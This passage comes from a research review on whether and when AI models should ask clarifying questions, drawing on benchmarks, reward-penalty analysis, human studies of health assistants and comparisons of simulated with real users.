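*LHAW* also includes omissions it calls "benign", meaning that agents reliably succeed without the missing information. These are the closest thing in the benchmark to clear requests. On the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 58% of trials with a benign omission and in 74% of trials with an outcome-critical one. When the researchers had it write a plan first, it asked more often about benign omissions (88%) than outcome-critical ones (77%).

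These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the instructions told agents that the task might be missing critical information and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. There were also only 15 office tasks with benign omissions.

### Which remedies work?

**Clear requests in the training data.** A model can't learn from its reward to leave clear requests alone if its training data contains none. But CIGAsk shows that including them isn't enough, since Qwen still responded to about 26% of clear requests with a question after training on mostly clear requests. Nobody in these studies trained the same model with and without clear requests, so we don't know how much including them helps.

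The share of training requests that are underspecified probably matters too. If it is half, but only a tenth of real requests are underspecified, the model will learn to expect missing details in requests that are usually complete.

Negative criteria can keep models from asking too often only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a rubric gives $g$ points for a necessary question and deducts $n$ for a needless one. Asking then raises the expected score whenever the probability that the question is necessary exceeds $n/(g+n)$. If $g$ is 7 and $n$ is 1, this threshold is 1/8. Increasing $n$ to 7 raises it to 1/2.

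CIGAsk's penalty is the closest to a test of this, but Li and colleagues changed the reward for asking by the same amount whenever they changed the penalty. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding targeted negative criteria to rubrics but leave testing this to future work. The three signs in *LHAW* could serve as such criteria, although in that benchmark they have only been used to evaluate models, not to train them.

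A fixed penalty for each question doesn't require anyone to label requests as clear. For a second dataset, Li and colleagues applied a penalty of 0.03 per turn in the first stage of training, but they did this to keep long conversations stable and don't report how it affected needless questions.

*LHAW* tested something similar without training, by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 how busy the user was. The table shows how many questions the model asked in 300 trials, and how much its average score for partial progress rose when it could ask.

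| What the agent learned about the user | Questions | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Sitting and waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 |

Going from 124 questions to 186 added 6.6 points, or about 0.11 per question. Going from 186 to 266 added only 2.3, or about 0.03 per question. If 0.05 points were deducted for each question, the agent that learned nothing about the user would do best.

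The message about a very busy user reduced the number of questions by 33% compared with no message, but it also reduced the gain by 28%. The agent dropped useful questions almost as readily as useless ones. A model that is discouraged from asking still has to identify which questions to drop.

Results for SGP, a training method with an adjustable penalty for questions, support the same conclusion. According to figures Li and colleagues quote, a model trained with SGP asked questions on 42.9% of ambiguous requests and 20.6% of clear ones. CIGAsk was much more selective with the same starting model, Gemma 2 9B, though the two evaluations weren't identical.

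In AskBench's two-turn test, the model can ask only once before it must answer. This limit reduced redundant questioning on the maths problems from 35.4% to 4.4% for the model trained on false claims, while accuracy rose from 38.8% to 41.8%. One question is enough for these problems because each lacks only one fact.

The limit did more harm on questions with several missing facts, which averaged 3.7 listed items in a sample that Zhao and colleagues checked. Redundant questioning fell from 14.1% to 1.8%, but the share of cases in which the model obtained every fact fell from 80.7% to 42.4%, and its accuracy fell from 61.7% to 19.7%. Part of the drop in accuracy came from stricter scoring, which counted any attempt to answer in the first message as a failure.

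A limit on turns also doesn't prevent the first needless question. With only two turns, the models trained on AskBench still asked questions on three or four of the eight clear tasks.

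## How do people respond when an assistant asks?

A question helps only if the user notices it, knows the answer and is willing to give it. Most of the experiments described so far couldn't test this, because a language model played the user. Studies with real users suggest that people often like an assistant that asks about their health but easily overlook questions in a long reply.

### Why people leave facts out

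People often don't know which facts matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, point out that doctors interview their patients for this reason.

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a man in a Google study who typed "Normal acceptable range of platelets". The assistant replied with three questions, including whether he had any medical conditions or took any medicines that could affect his platelets. He answered only the first question, giving his count as 642,000. In his next two messages he ruled out recent infections and inflammatory conditions. He then mentioned that he took hydroxyurea, a drug that lowers platelet counts, but only after the assistant asked about medicines a second time.

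The researchers list his topic as essential thrombocytosis, a disorder in which the body makes too many platelets. He probably knew his diagnosis, the most useful fact, from the start, but it may not have seemed relevant because he had asked about the normal range. He also answered only one question from each list of three.

Writing everything down takes effort too. In the human study by Pranav M R and colleagues, participants described a photo that they could look at for as long as they liked. Their first requests had a median length of 74 words and still left out details that came up in later questions.

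A few people hold facts back on purpose. One participant in Bean and colleagues' study seems to have withheld information to check the model's suggestions against it later.

### Good models, poor results with people

Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios, covering conditions from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose a level of care from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Doctors had decided the right answers in advance.

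| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using a language model chose the right level of care about as often as the control group. They did worse at naming medical conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

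Bean and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from missing information, though they don't make one themselves. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of cases, or about 69% on average. That is 26 points lower than when the models had the whole scenario. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer, often because participants left out a condition that the model had correctly suggested.

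Missing facts probably explain much of the first loss, though the models also misread some messages. Missing facts may also have contributed to the second loss. A model that lacks a decisive symptom has to suggest several possibilities, which the user must then choose between. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct.

The researchers also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Participants added symptoms later in seven of those 16, either unprompted or because the model asked, but not in the other nine. Better questions might have helped there, but they wouldn't have helped people who had already received the right suggestion and didn't use it.

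The data come from 2024, and newer models may ask more or explain themselves better. Bean and colleagues doubt that higher scores on medical tests will automatically carry over to real users. The models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions where people using them scored below 20%.

### Google's first three studies

Sayres and colleagues ran four studies with 163 people in total, who all brought their own health questions. In the first three, each participant tried two assistants during a one-hour interview while a researcher asked about the experience.

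In the first study, ten people wanted to know what was causing their symptoms. One assistant answered immediately and added questions at the end. The other asked only questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight people preferred the assistant that asked first. One said it was more like talking to a doctor, and felt more confident because the assistant asked for more information first.

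With ten people, the 95% confidence interval for that preference runs from about 44% to 97%. The participants had set aside an hour to talk about their health, so they may have been more patient than someone typing a question at home. Many also wanted advice on managing a condition, and getting it from these assistants took them more effort.

For the second study, Google therefore built an assistant that answered straight away and also asked questions, and compared it with an untuned model. The 11 participants had a wider range of needs, including treatment for conditions they already knew about. Six preferred the assistant tuned to ask, three preferred the untuned model and one had no preference. (The counts add up to ten.)

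But only one participant in ten directly answered the tuned assistant's questions, compared with nine or ten out of ten in the first study. The others usually asked about something else or requested more detail. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one took them as "rhetorical questions to consider". Sayres and colleagues blame the long replies, which sometimes put questions at the end and sometimes in the middle. But when the researchers asked about length, participants tended to say they liked the longer answers.

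Participants' changing needs may explain part of the drop, since someone comparing treatments has less reason to describe symptoms. Still, a grader checking for a question would have given credit for one in the middle of a long answer, even though most people who read it didn't respond.

The third study tested two screen layouts with 12 people. One had a single column, with the questions directly below the answer. The other had two columns, with the conversation and questions on the left and the answer on the right. Six people preferred two columns, four preferred the single column, and one had no preference. Those who liked two columns said the conversation felt more natural, while those who liked the single column found it less confusing. Everyone preferred to see the answer immediately rather than click a button to open it.

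### Google's randomised comparison

The fourth study compared Google's "Wayfinding AI", which was tuned to ask questions and used the two-column layout, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in an ordinary single column. The 130 participants used both systems for at least three minutes each, in random order and without knowing which was which.

The Wayfinding AI's first reply contained a specific clarifying question in 88% of the conversations that participants shared, compared with 8% for the baseline. Participants rated each assistant after using it, then compared the two.

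| Aspect | Separate ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Wayfinding AI higher | Wayfinding AI preferred |
| Relevance of its questions | Wayfinding AI higher | Wayfinding AI preferred |
| Tailoring to the user's situation | Wayfinding AI higher | Wayfinding AI preferred |
| Understanding of the user's goal | Wayfinding AI higher | Wayfinding AI preferred |
| Efficiency | Wayfinding AI higher | No clear preference |
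| Ease of use | No clear difference | No clear preference |
| Choice for a future topic | Not asked | No clear preference |

The paper's introduction lists efficiency among the Wayfinding AI's advantages, but that advantage appears only in the separate ratings. The result for relevant questions is unsurprising, because 90% of the baseline's first replies contained no question.

The higher helpfulness ratings are better evidence that people valued the exchange. But participants had no clear preference about which assistant to use next time, and that was the survey question closest to an overall judgment. Perhaps the better answers didn't seem worth the extra work, or perhaps strong preferences for and against being asked questions balanced out.

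The Wayfinding AI's effect on conversation length seems to depend on what people wanted to know. When they asked about the cause of symptoms, conversations averaged 4.96 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 3.29 with the baseline. For other topics, the averages were 3.43 with the Wayfinding AI and 4.44 with the baseline, a difference that could be due to chance. A longer conversation can mean that someone is interested or that they are still waiting for a useful answer. People using the Wayfinding AI also supplied facts about themselves more often, while people using the baseline more often asked for elaboration or moved to another topic.

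The model and the screen layout changed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The two-column screen made the questions hard to miss and kept the current answer in view. People might have ignored the same model's questions in a single column, as in the second study, and the baseline might have scored better with a clearer layout. Testing both models in both layouts would separate the two effects.

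### Fewer questions and closer pictures

In a preregistered study, Pranav M R and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B before and after training it to recover hidden details from simulated users, and kept the screen the same for both versions. Seventy-six people each completed six rounds, for a total of 456, half with each version. In each round, a participant wrote a request for an image matching a photo and answered the assistant's questions one at a time. They could stop at any point, with a limit of 15 questions, and the assistant then wrote the final description for an image generator. The researchers promised participants a bonus for a close match.

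| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photo | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the dialogue | 195 | 267 |
| Time taken, in seconds | 534 | 440 |

The first row compares the final image with one generated from the participant's first request alone. The researchers measured similarity by converting each image into a list of numbers and calculating how closely the lists point in the same direction, where 1 is a perfect match. Training nearly doubled the gain, but both gains are small on that scale. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they could see a difference or were happier with the result.

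The advantage was clearest when people answered three to five questions. It wasn't statistically significant when they answered none or only one, which suggests that it came from the conversation rather than from a better guess at the start.

People answered fewer questions from the trained model, but after adjustment for differences between rounds, its questions were about 21 words longer than the untrained model's, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. The trained model tended to ask broad questions about what the picture should include, while the untrained one asked more yes-or-no questions about single details. Rounds with the trained model were still 94 seconds shorter on average. This may be partly because people spent less time waiting, since the trained model generated about half as many tokens, mostly by reasoning less before it wrote.

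Neither version decided when to stop asking, so the study tests which questions to ask rather than whether to ask. Participants could find every answer in the photo, whereas a broad question won't help a patient who doesn't know the answer.

### What the human studies leave out

None of these studies measured whether questions improve anyone's health. Google told its participants not to treat the information as advice or act on it, and the survey recorded their opinions rather than whether they had reached the right conclusion. Bean and colleagues checked people's decisions but didn't compare a model that asks questions with one that doesn't. Repeating their experiment with Google's two assistants would come closer to showing whether questions help.

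The studies also provide little evidence about people who see a question and leave. Google required participants to spend at least three minutes with each assistant, and Pranav M R and colleagues paid only for completed sessions. Their participants could refuse further questions but still received a picture. We still don't know how many users would leave without any advice, and the choice between asking a question and giving a conditional answer depends on that number.

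Google's participants used each assistant only once. With repeated use, people might learn to include their age and medicines in the first message, or they might get tired of an assistant that asks for these details every time.

The studies also leave out the loss of privacy that can come with answering. Google recruited people who were already willing to discuss a health question with an AI. In the fourth study, it gave them anonymous accounts and excluded mental health questions. Bean and colleagues' participants described an invented patient's symptoms, and Pranav M R and colleagues' participants described photographs, so neither group had to reveal anything about their own health.

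### How simulated users differ from real ones

Training usually relies on simulated users because a model may need many thousands of conversations. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators tended to give complete information early and cooperate even when the agent made mistakes. For example, a simulator might open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a real customer would ask for help with a return and give only a first name.

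| | Real people | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. A model trained with simulated users could learn to ask too little, because they volunteer facts without being asked, or too much, because they never get annoyed.

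*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found a similar difference in politeness. Agents asked questions in 56.3% of their turns with people and 51.8% with simulated users, which is consistent with real people leaving out more information.

Pranav M R and colleagues told their simulator to withhold information. When they checked its answers to the model used in the human study, only 1% of the hidden details it revealed were ones the model hadn't asked about. Patience was harder to imitate, since their impatient simulator answered about two thirds of the questions allowed, while real people answered 19% with the trained model and 33% with the untrained one. When the simulator stopped was also random, whereas people stopped sooner with the model that asked better questions. The researchers suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough, and that future simulators should do the same.

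Simulated patients can make an assistant look safer than it is. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with GPT-4o, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with under 34.5% for people. How well the simulated patients did on a scenario also did not predict how well people did on it.

Simulated users may also respond to corrections differently from real users, which matters particularly for training on false claims. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examines real chats in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed the user's position. Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, and what it disputed depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on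 Claude came close to real users, so developers have to check each simulator.

These differences can decide whether training works. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results on writing tasks. Training with an ordinary language model told to play a user raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people preferred the trained assistant to the original only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant 58.1% of the time.

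A simulator trained on real messages can still be unrealistic in some settings. Zhou and colleagues report that UserLM, which other researchers trained this way, resembled real customers less closely than most of the general-purpose models in their main results. They suspect that it struggled to follow the detailed instructions for each customer's role.

Pranav M R and colleagues, by contrast, trained with an ordinary language model playing the user and got better results with people. Their simulator had a full description of the photo, and their reward counted specific details, whereas Suh and colleagues rewarded the general quality of a conversation. Simulated users may therefore be good enough to teach a model which facts to ask for, if they answer accurately. Teaching it when to stop is harder, because that depends on how many questions real people are willing to answer.
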